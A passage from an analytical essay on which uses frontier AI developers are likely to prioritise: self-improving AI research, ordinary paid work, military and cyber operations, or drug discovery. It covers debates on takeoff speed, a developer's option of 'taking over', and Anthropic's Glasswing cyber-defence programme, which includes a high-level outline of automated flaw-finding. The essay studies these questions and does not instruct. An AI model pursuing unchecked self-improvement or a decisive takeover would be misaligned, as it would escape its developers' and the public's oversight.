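Some of the labels are debatable. Planning a study is labelled as requiring more than reasoning, while teaching medicine is not. But the choice of occupation matters more than the labels. AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials, and no regulator requires a person to write the training code. Mistakes also do less harm in AI research than in surgery, because a laboratory can use a model that has one brilliant idea and fifty bad ones if it has enough computing time to test them.

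Research means doing new things, often without an established method or an agreed test of success, so an AI has fewer examples to learn from than it has for bookkeeping. A list of the tasks in AI research would help show how much of the job is like this. Epoch AI proposed one in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), to track which parts remain unautomated.

A month after the first argument, Erdil and Barnett made a better one for the case of AI research. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) suggest that software engineering may be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI takes over. They distinguish automating tasks from automating the whole job. Compilers already produce nearly all machine code, and a web developer can now do in a few lines what took a lot of custom code in 2000, yet the number of software engineers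 has grown. What remains is work such as deciding what to build, following vague instructions from a customer, and avoiding choices that will be hard to undo later. This work is hard to grade automatically, which makes it hard to train a model to do it. An AI that could do all of it could do nearly anything a person does at a computer.

If this is true of software engineering, it should be at least as true of AI research, which includes a lot of software engineering and also needs research taste. Some later evidence fits this. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models can often complete enormous software projects when the result is easy to check. Its author raised their estimate of the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, a big increase that still makes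 full automation by then less likely than not.

The same standard would delay the automation of ordinary jobs, though. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of AI on paid digital work other than coding. They found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession. Most office jobs are some way off too if AI has to do the whole job, and if doing parts of a job counts, AI was already doing parts of AI research when Erdil and Barnett wrote.

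Erdil and Barnett give good grounds for expecting AI to do a large share of ordinary office work before it fully automates AI research. Their argument is much less useful for predicting which work a developer will give its AI in the meantime, because the developer has no reason to wait until AI can do a researcher's whole job before using it in research.

Ordinary work may also change slowly even after AI is able to do it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. A single laboratory of AI experts can reorganise around a new tool much faster than a whole economy can. AI might therefore change AI research before it changes routine office work, even if it becomes able to do the office work first.

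### Hanson's objection to turning inward

Robin Hanson gave a different reason for expecting companies that trade to do better. He doubted that a company as closed as his imaginary UberTool would improve quickly, because it would cut itself off from most sources of improvement.

Hanson did not think Douglas Engelbart's team had failed for lack of a few key insights. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, he doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use them. Hanson granted that a set of tools sometimes improves itself rapidly for a while, but he thought such bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the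 world economy.

Hanson had been making the general point for years. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that people who write about the future underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made most of what they needed. For instance, they imagine self-sufficient space colonies, though one in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build it. Hanson wrote that small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

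Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He accepted that a company that buys its chips and electricity can't improve either of them, so its gains can build on one another only through the work it does itself. He thought AI would be different because it would do more and more of the work that companies leave to suppliers. He also doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned, because two AIs that had each formed a concept of an apple would have stored it in effectively different languages. Hanson replied that this was typical of a young field full of visionaries, and that commercial software makers try much harder to share standards. He also did not believe that one clever design would be enough. According to the notes of a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2016), he thought the brain consists of many modules with different structures, which makes it unlikely that a few insights would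 improve everything at once.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has proved entirely right so far. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and today's models come from something rather close to that. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and models do this when they train on human writing. The trade he expected also exists, and frontier developers even buy some of the material for improving their models from other companies. Mechanize, Erdil and Barnett's company, builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading developers, which train their models in them. (The company's long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work, so the two men have a stake in broad automation.) But the developer's employee whom Toner and colleagues heard from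 was using internal AI tools to produce thousands of training environments. If that becomes normal, developers will need fewer suppliers like Mechanize, and Yudkowsky will have been right that the work would move in-house.

Hanson's objection is also strongest against an isolated company, and a company can be secretive without being isolated. It can buy chips, data and talent from others while keeping its own discoveries to itself. It gives up the money it would have made by selling them and what it would have learned from customers using the product in ways nobody planned. These losses are real, but much smaller than those from doing without the world economy.

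Whether they are worth paying depends on what the company expects to gain from a lead. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if no one shares anything.
- Progress is steeper. A company that keeps to itself could pull away from others that do the same, but if everyone trades, no one gets far ahead.
- Progress has cliffs, and one discovery could give a company the option of taking over, whatever it had shared before.

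In the first two cases a company does well to sell and trade as long as others do, but in the third it has a strong reason to concentrate on reaching the cliff. Yudkowsky put AI in the third group. Hanson thought that anyone who claimed this for AI but for no earlier technology needed a "damn good additional argument", and he worried that talk of an all-or-nothing race would cause one. He hoped that firms would seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves become dependent on one another, because each expected the others to do the same.

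### Who pays for the chips

A developer that neglects its customers risks losing its funding, as Engelbart's team did. The financing argument is that training a frontier model costs more than any developer could pay from its own savings, so developers rely on outside investors and lenders, who want to see income. A developer would therefore have to sell first, even if it cared only about self-improvement.

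Customers also pay for research more directly. Inference Magazine points out that compute for serving customers can pay for itself, but compute for experiments and training has to be funded from the profit margin on those customers, so a thin margin means less research. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too much, they damage their margins, and if they buy too little, their customers run into usage limits and leave.

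Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei on what would happen if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027 because it expected its revenue to keep growing tenfold each year. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. He preferred to buy less and risk turning customers away. A company that planned to sell nothing until its AI had improved itself would be taking a much bigger risk of the same kind, because it would have no revenue to cover a delay.

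But lenders are fairly patient. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme of data centres and chips that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for the chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and its payments go towards the debt. The chip supplier, Broadcom, agreed to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and with a lower claim on repayment, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how much compute the leading developers can get.

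This shows that a company can spend money before earning it, so the simple version of the argument fails. A weaker version still holds, in which an existing business makes it easier to borrow. The lenders were buying a claim on five years of payments, and Anthropic already had a fast-growing business from which to make them. A company with no product and no date for one would have had little to offer lenders, and a supplier like Broadcom would have had less reason to back it.

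Some investors do back companies that put self-improvement first. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that start-ups working on recursive self-improvement raised more than $3 billion in about half a year. One of them, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. The article adds that none of these companies has yet built an AI that completes the full cycle of improving itself, and that investors have begun to treat the research itself as the product. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported that another of the start-ups, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $650 million and then committed about two-thirds of it to a single contract for Amazon's computing power. Its founders evidently did not need a large business to get started.

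These sums are small by the standards of the frontier, however. All the start-ups in Huxiu's count together raised about 6% of what lenders put into Anthropic's programme. At least one of them also plans to have customers. Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. It plans to sell its self-improving research to everyone, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Investors will evidently pay for a company to begin with self-improvement, but the $3 billion raised across the whole field would not keep even one start-up level with Anthropic for long.

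## The case that weapons and medicine come first

Some people expect whoever controls a powerful AI to use it first on their most urgent problem, which will often be defence or disease. A company can usually put off selling something for a few months if it expects to gain by waiting, but a country at war or a person with cancer may not be able to wait that long. A state wants a military advantage before its rival has one. Patients want cures in time to benefit from them, drug companies want to sell those cures, and founders of two leading AI developers have described better health as one of the best things AI could bring.

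A government that expects an attack acts out of urgency, without comparing the return on air defence with the return on automated bookkeeping, and it may prefer a mediocre tool today to an excellent one in two years. So weapons and medicine could come first even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value lies in ordinary work and Yudkowsky is right about the returns on reinvestment.

### Who makes the argument

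In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger point out that armed forces have rarely paid for basic science but have been quick to take over promising research and speed it up, as they did with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. If the military advantage of AI becomes clear, they think government agencies may seize civilian AI research too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that AI could rupture the balance of power between states. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of that paper, Hendrycks (2025) wrote that governments see AI as "a means to military dominance" and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this.

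Demis Hassabis believes that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health", as he repeated in a note to staff published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he leads for Google's parent, Alphabet. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

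But neither Amodei nor Hassabis is really making a claim about which use of AI comes first. Amodei's timeline starts only once there is "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. A developer would have to do a great deal of AI R&D to build that. Google DeepMind also did not follow Hassabis when he moved towards medicine. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the Gemini models, and in the same announcement Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company had to accelerate its work and stay at the frontier. Someone can believe that the purpose of AI is to cure disease and still think the quickest way to do that is to build a better AI.

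### Cyber operations

Hacking is the military use that most resembles AI research. An agent looking for a flaw reads a program's code, guesses where it might mishandle input, writes an input to test the guess, and runs the program to see whether it crashes. If it doesn't, the agent tries something else. Each attempt takes few resources, has a clear result, and needs no factory or firing range. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a survey of the literature, cites an argument by Dubber and Lazar that AI agents for cyberattacks are the most urgent military threat from AI and do not require superintelligence. Unlike a missile, such an agent can copy itself, spread its work over many computers, and keep spare copies of its data.

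In April 2026 Anthropic treated cyber defence as more urgent than ordinary sales. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not offer the model to the public. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

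The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

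Glasswing is good evidence that an urgent use can take priority over paying customers, but much weaker evidence that it can take priority over AI R&D. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which a model also needs to write training code. The company apparently got a powerful cyber tool as a by-product of making a better model, and it could lend that tool to defenders without taking its own researchers off other work.

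Anthropic hurried because other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and some might be less careful. Defenders gain from finding a flaw only if they fix it before an attacker finds it, so an adequate model now is more useful to them than a better one next year.

Attackers do not need to wait for the best model either. According to Anthropic, AI has sharply lowered the cost, effort and skill needed to find and exploit a flaw. An attacker could combine automated tools with a cheap open model or with illegally resold access to a better one. Even an old method of attack does more damage when attackers can repeat it cheaply.

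Finding flaws in software is much faster than fixing them. The people who maintain a program have to confirm each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then everyone who uses the program has to install it. Anthropic held back the details of many flaws because no fix was ready. A better AI can write the fix, but it can't easily speed up installation, which can require a hospital to switch off its machines.

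Ordinary military staff work is also done mostly with software, and the armed forces started using AI for it early. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a court order that dates the US Department of Defense's use of Claude in military operations to 2024. At that time, Anthropic's own programmers were still copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, lists the uses Anthropic has named, including intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. It adds that Claude reportedly played some part in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If "first" means first in time, the military arguably was using frontier models seriously before those models did much AI research.

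### Drones and other hardware

Weapons that someone has to build are different. In September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge planned to tell the services by 4 December to create careers in robotics, to discuss new legal powers with Congress by the end of the year, and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

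This schedule is rushed, allowing a year for what is mainly a reorganisation. It also came after an earlier order to reorganise. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems, who would report directly to senior leaders. A cleverer AI would speed up hardly any of these steps. An AI could draft the legislation in a minute, but Congress has to authorise a new command of this type, and the services have to recruit and train people to fly and repair the drones. Officers also have to work out doctrine, the agreed way in which forces use a weapon, and they do this mostly through exercises.

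A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons also sets out how officials approve a weapon that can choose and attack targets without an operator, and it requires that commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the department was using any frontier model inside such a weapon. So the use of these models in autonomous weapons, the military use that people picture most readily, was well behind their use in planning and hacking, even though all three are urgent.

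### From AlphaFold to a new drug

AI had a success in medicine even earlier than in the military. A protein is a long chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and chemists who know the shape can look for a molecule that fits it. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) write in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting that shape. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

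AlphaFold therefore came years before AI could do much AI research. But its developers built it only to predict protein structures, so they never had to choose whether a general-purpose AI should work on proteins or on its own successor. AlphaFold is better evidence of how long the rest of drug development takes. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis believes that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer can make it 1,000 times more efficient. But in February 2026, more than five years after AlphaFold 2, Isomorphic Labs was still testing its cancer drugs outside the human body and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year.

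Other AI-designed drugs are further along. Rentosertib is the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a candidate drug. The company named the candidate in February 2021, began a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers in 2022, and gave the drug to the first patients in 2023.

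Xu and colleagues published the results in June 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The 71 patients in the trial took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but with groups this small the true difference could be much larger or smaller. Finding out whether the drug helps people live longer would take a larger and longer trial.

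The stage that AI sped up most took a year and a half, and the stages from drug candidate to published result took more than four years. If a better AI had designed the molecule overnight, the results in patients would have come in December 2023 at the earliest.

AI could reach patients much sooner by prescribing drugs that already exist, though even then approval might come in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI write new prescriptions for acne from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a sample each week. This pilot needs no new drug or long trial, but the state would still have to wait for enough people with acne to seek treatment. It would want to see the first 100 cases before reducing oversight, even though a more capable AI would make fewer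 mistakes in them.

### Which delays a better AI could shorten

Amodei's concept of the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a task, is useful here. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist. He lists five things that can hold up a project: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Some of these are fixed only in the short run. For instance, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from animals.

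Applied to the examples above, the approach gives roughly this:

| Step | Could a better AI shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in software | Yes, greatly |
| Getting everyone to install the correction | A little |
| Choosing a drug target and designing a molecule | Yes, greatly |
| Experiments on cells and animals | It could make fewer of them necessary, but each takes as long as before |
| Recruiting patients for a trial | Yes, if the drug works much better |
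| Watching patients for a set period | Only by finding early signs that reliably predict the outcome |
| Regulators' review | The paperwork, but not waits that the law requires |
| Designing a drone | Yes |
| Building factories and training crews | Slowly |
| New laws, appointments and doctrine | Hardly |

The entry on recruiting patients is the least obvious. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell their benefit from chance. The statistics support him. For a simple trial comparing two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual threshold for significance, each group needs about n = 16σ²/δ² patients, where δ is the drug's average benefit and σ measures how much patients differ from one another. Because δ is squared, a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients.

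If a drug's benefit is a fifth of a standard deviation, the trial needs about 400 patients in each group, which takes 40 months at 20 recruits a month. Doubling the benefit reduces this to about 100 patients in each group and 10 months of recruitment. If every patient has to take the drug for a year, the whole trial shortens from 52 months to 22, and it would take more than 12 months however large the benefit.

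Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in about two. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once AI designs better drugs, trials might take a year. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* calls this common view flawed, because the biggest barriers to progress today are "rarely a lack of intelligence". The rentosertib trial partly supports her. Its patients took the drug for only 12 weeks, yet about two years passed between the first dose and the published results. Most of that time went on organising the trial, finding patients, analysing the data and publishing it. People could speed up these steps without AI, but they have mostly failed to do so.

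Amodei himself does not expect the delays to vanish. He bases his estimate for biology on the observation that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. As evidence that a lack of cleverness is holding biology back, he cites CRISPR, which biologists knew about in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use to edit genes. He is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, since many experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes a minimum amount of time.

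### Whether an urgent user can wait

The obvious reply to the argument from urgency is that better AI also makes better weapons and drugs, so it may be worth waiting. Some of the people most worried about military competition accept this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage". *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that the side that automates AI R&D first could use its growing lead to interfere with its rivals' AI and develop entirely new weapons.

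Turchin and Denkenberger translate a passage from a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem in which a character imagines two superpowers that hand their military planning to electronic brains. He says that in an arms race, such a brain will first demand its own enlargement, and "All the rest is derivative." If he is right, a state that wants weapons above everything else will improve its AI first.

The reply to this is that a state at risk can't be sure it has time to improve its AI first. Suppose a government thinks there is a 3% chance each month that an enemy will attack its power grid. With its present AI, it could secure the grid in 12 months. If it spent eight months improving the AI first, securing the grid would take only six more, for a total of 14. The chance of an attack before the grid is secure is 31% if the government starts now and 35% if it improves the AI first. It might well accept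 the extra four percentage points in exchange for much better protection. But if the improvement takes six months longer than planned, the chance rises to 46%.

So the choice depends heavily on how well anyone can predict the next gain in AI, and a cautious government has reason to take the protection it can get. Security work also rarely brings its full benefit all at once, although it does in this example. Each flaw engineers fix makes the grid a little safer the same day, which is another reason to start now.

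In medicine, the appeal to a dying patient is moving but not very relevant. A person with a year to live will get nothing from a drug project that starts today, whichever AI works on it, unless they can join an early trial. The patients who would benefit are mostly people who will be ill in five or ten years. They might prefer a six-month delay if it led to a drug that worked twice as well and could be proven in a trial with a quarter as many patients. Today's patients have more to gain from AI in ordinary care, such as help in choosing between existing treatments, which requires a reliable model soon.

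A developer may be able to pursue the urgent uses and improve its AI at the same time. Clinical trials and drone crew training need people and money but few chips, so these slow parts of the urgent uses hardly compete with AI R&D for compute. It makes sense to start them early, with whatever drug or weapon is good enough, and to improve the AI while they run. The competition is mainly over the fast parts, such as searching code for flaws or designing molecules, where a better model helps most. Cyber defence is the exception that supports putting urgent uses first, because it is fast, needs a lot of compute, and loses much of its value if it comes late.

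### Who decides

The order may depend on whose AI it is, since a company and a government may rank the uses differently. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over how much a developer's preferences count.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Later it reportedly asked the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company supported all lawful national security uses except two, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

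In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an AI with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

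The two sides in the lawsuit have similar views on who should make military decisions. Anthropic has written that operational decisions are the military's job and that no private company should take part in them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the point more sharply in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". But they disagree about whether a supplier may rule out certain uses in advance. Nobody in the dispute argued that Anthropic should do military work before it improved its models, or asked for a share of its chips.

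The government still has considerable influence over a developer's priorities. A $200 million contract would be little more than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it had reached by November 2025, so the money alone would not persuade the company to reorganise its research. But Reuters reports that Anthropic estimates it lost billions of dollars in business through the blacklisting. A government that can do that much damage over two exceptions in a contract could probably make a company take its military customers seriously.

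If a government went further and took over a laboratory, as Turchin and Denkenberger think possible, its priorities would replace the company's. It might not put weapons first if it felt safe for the next few years, since it could then follow the advice of Lem's character and improve the AI itself. A government that expected an attack within months would want whatever it could use in time.

Patients have no comparable power to requisition a data centre, so medicine's place in the order depends on what companies, investors and health services will pay for. Hassabis seems to have avoided having to rank medicine against other uses of AI, at least for his own projects. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in May that it had raised money from a group of international investors, so its drug research no longer depends only on how much Alphabet wants to spend on medicine.

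## The views that self-improvement has no clear start, or should be delayed

The arguments for putting AI R&D, paid work, weapons or medicine first all assume that a developer or government will have a capable model and have to choose what it does next. Some people doubt that the choice will ever come up in that form, because AI already does small parts of AI research and will gradually do more. Others think developers do have a choice and should delay using AI to improve AI.

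### Mediocre before great

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He was arguing against the view that a small group will make a breakthrough and its AI will pull ahead of a world much like today's. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already be very valuable.

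Christiano puts this in terms of money in a passage that he and Yudkowsky later argued over (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Christiano also expects the world's output to double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

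If he is right, a developer never has to choose between ordinary products and a machine that can improve itself, because each step is too small to need a decision from the board. The model that saves the developer's researchers a few hours a week is also the one customers pay for, and next year's model saves more hours and sells better.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never come close to building a nuclear plant. Christiano answers that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the only example available. He asked for an example of a company that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas before he did and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. So far the history of language models looks more like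 Christiano's account, with a long series of products that each sold better than the last. But people were still directing the research behind those products, so this history doesn't cover the stage that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

### AI research as one service among many

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar conclusion from the way engineers build software. He argued that if AI keeps advancing, people will be able to automate any human task bit by bit. Whatever people still do in AI R&D is a human task, so they will automate AI R&D bit by bit too.

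Drexler, who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes AI R&D as a set of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them needs a machine that is good at everything. A company could automate them all with separate systems, each of which stays the same while it works on something else. This process might produce an AI that transforms itself, but it doesn't need one. Drexler thinks such an AI would be strictly harder to build, so he expects the shortest route to an intelligence explosion not to involve one.

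In this view, AI research is one service among many, like translation or aircraft design, except that its customers want new AI services.

Three examples show how far back this goes:

- A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a chip can run. Its developers often use the current version to compile the next one, so a compiler helps to produce its own successor. Programmers have worked like this for decades.
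- In automated model search, researchers set out a range of possible designs for a neural network. A program picks a design, trains it, measures how well it does, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Drexler cites searches from 2017 that found superior designs. People still had to define the range, and he expected that to continue for some time.
- Coding assistants came later and do more varied work. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence mentions a machine-learning researcher who put off coding tasks for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

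It is hard to say which of these marked the start of AI improving AI, because the compiler wasn't AI, the search program could do only one task, and the researcher was still in charge. Anyone trying to decide whether to begin would have found the work already under way. Drexler complained that people waiting for a self-improving agent had become complacent about a process "already in operation".

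In his account, using an AI and improving it are also hard to separate. A maker of self-driving cars can collect experience from every car on the road, perhaps millions of miles a day, and use it to train a better driving system for all of them. The paid work produces the training data for the improvement, so it makes little sense to ask which should come first.

But a process with no clear start can still involve large decisions. Suppose a company gives its researchers a coding assistant one year, sets aside 2% of its compute for research agents the next, and later raises that share to 5% and then 30%. Nobody could say when the company began to use AI to improve AI, but the increase to 30% would take chips away from customers, and somebody would have to approve it. Christiano and Drexler give good reasons to stop asking which use of AI comes first. Their accounts are much less relevant to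 which use gets the most resources, or which one a developer protects when chips are short.

### A gradual start with a fast finish

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but perhaps by only a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, as he had in 2013. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, a single neutron produces about 1,000 in total and then the reaction dies out (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1,000). Raising the average to 1.001, a change of only a fifth of a percent, makes the total grow without limit, and after 10,000 rounds one neutron has become about 22,000.

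The comparison leaves out human researchers, who will keep making progress whether or not the AI's own contribution can sustain itself. Amdahl's law, an engineering formula, is more useful for a laboratory where people and AI share the work. If AI does a share *a* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest one step after another at their usual pace, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Research goes twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

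Suppose developers automate another tenth of the original work every year. Research doubles in speed after five years and reaches ten times its original speed after nine. During the tenth year, people stop being the limit, though research would not become infinitely fast, because experiments still need time and chips. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, even though the automation is steady. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the same pattern, in which the early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the later ones take much less.

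The formula also offers an argument against a fast finish. As long as people do a tenth of the work, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit. Human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff merged more code written by Claude. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly transforming research jobs but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

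In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gives rough estimates of how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. If such AI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that the change takes less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. He warns that these figures are still very much in flux. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper expect that once an AI can fully replace a laboratory's staff, the laboratory will be able to multiply its workforce by 100,000. They think vastly superhuman systems could follow in under a year.

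These estimates cover the whole economy or a fully automated laboratory, so they are little help in understanding the years in between, when the developer's decisions probably matter most. Yudkowsky described those years in a hypothetical story in his reply to Christiano. Google DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then applies the next generation to itself. The result is substantially better at rebuilding AIs, and the excited staff give it ten times as much computing time. Even in this story, the AI starts on other work and gradually comes to improve itself. But the staff's decision to give it more computing time is the kind of choice that Christiano's account seems to leave out.

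### What could stop a developer that is able to go on

People who want developers to hold back are thinking of decisions like that one. Chalmers allowed for them in his version of Good's argument, where each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. In a footnote, he divides defeaters into those due to too little motivation and those due to unfavourable circumstances.

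Chalmers's definition of a defeater is narrower than it looks. If research became too hard, that would not count as a defeater, because nobody would have had the ability in the first place. He kept the definition narrow on purpose, because if a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, his conclusion would amount to saying that the explosion will happen unless it doesn't. He admits that the boundary is blurred in places, and says that a shortage of resources could fall on either side.

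He doesn't predict whether people will hold back, but says that nothing within the study of AI can rule out that they will. He mentions that "we (or our successors)" might decide the explosion would be bad and prevent the research. His argument therefore supports a claim about what AI could lead to, but it isn't evidence that developers will pursue the loop. A company might refrain because it doesn't want the result, or because a law or an inspector stops it.

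### The Beijing red line

Scientists from China and the West proposed such a restriction in March 2024 in Beijing, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, and that the officials were enthusiastic.

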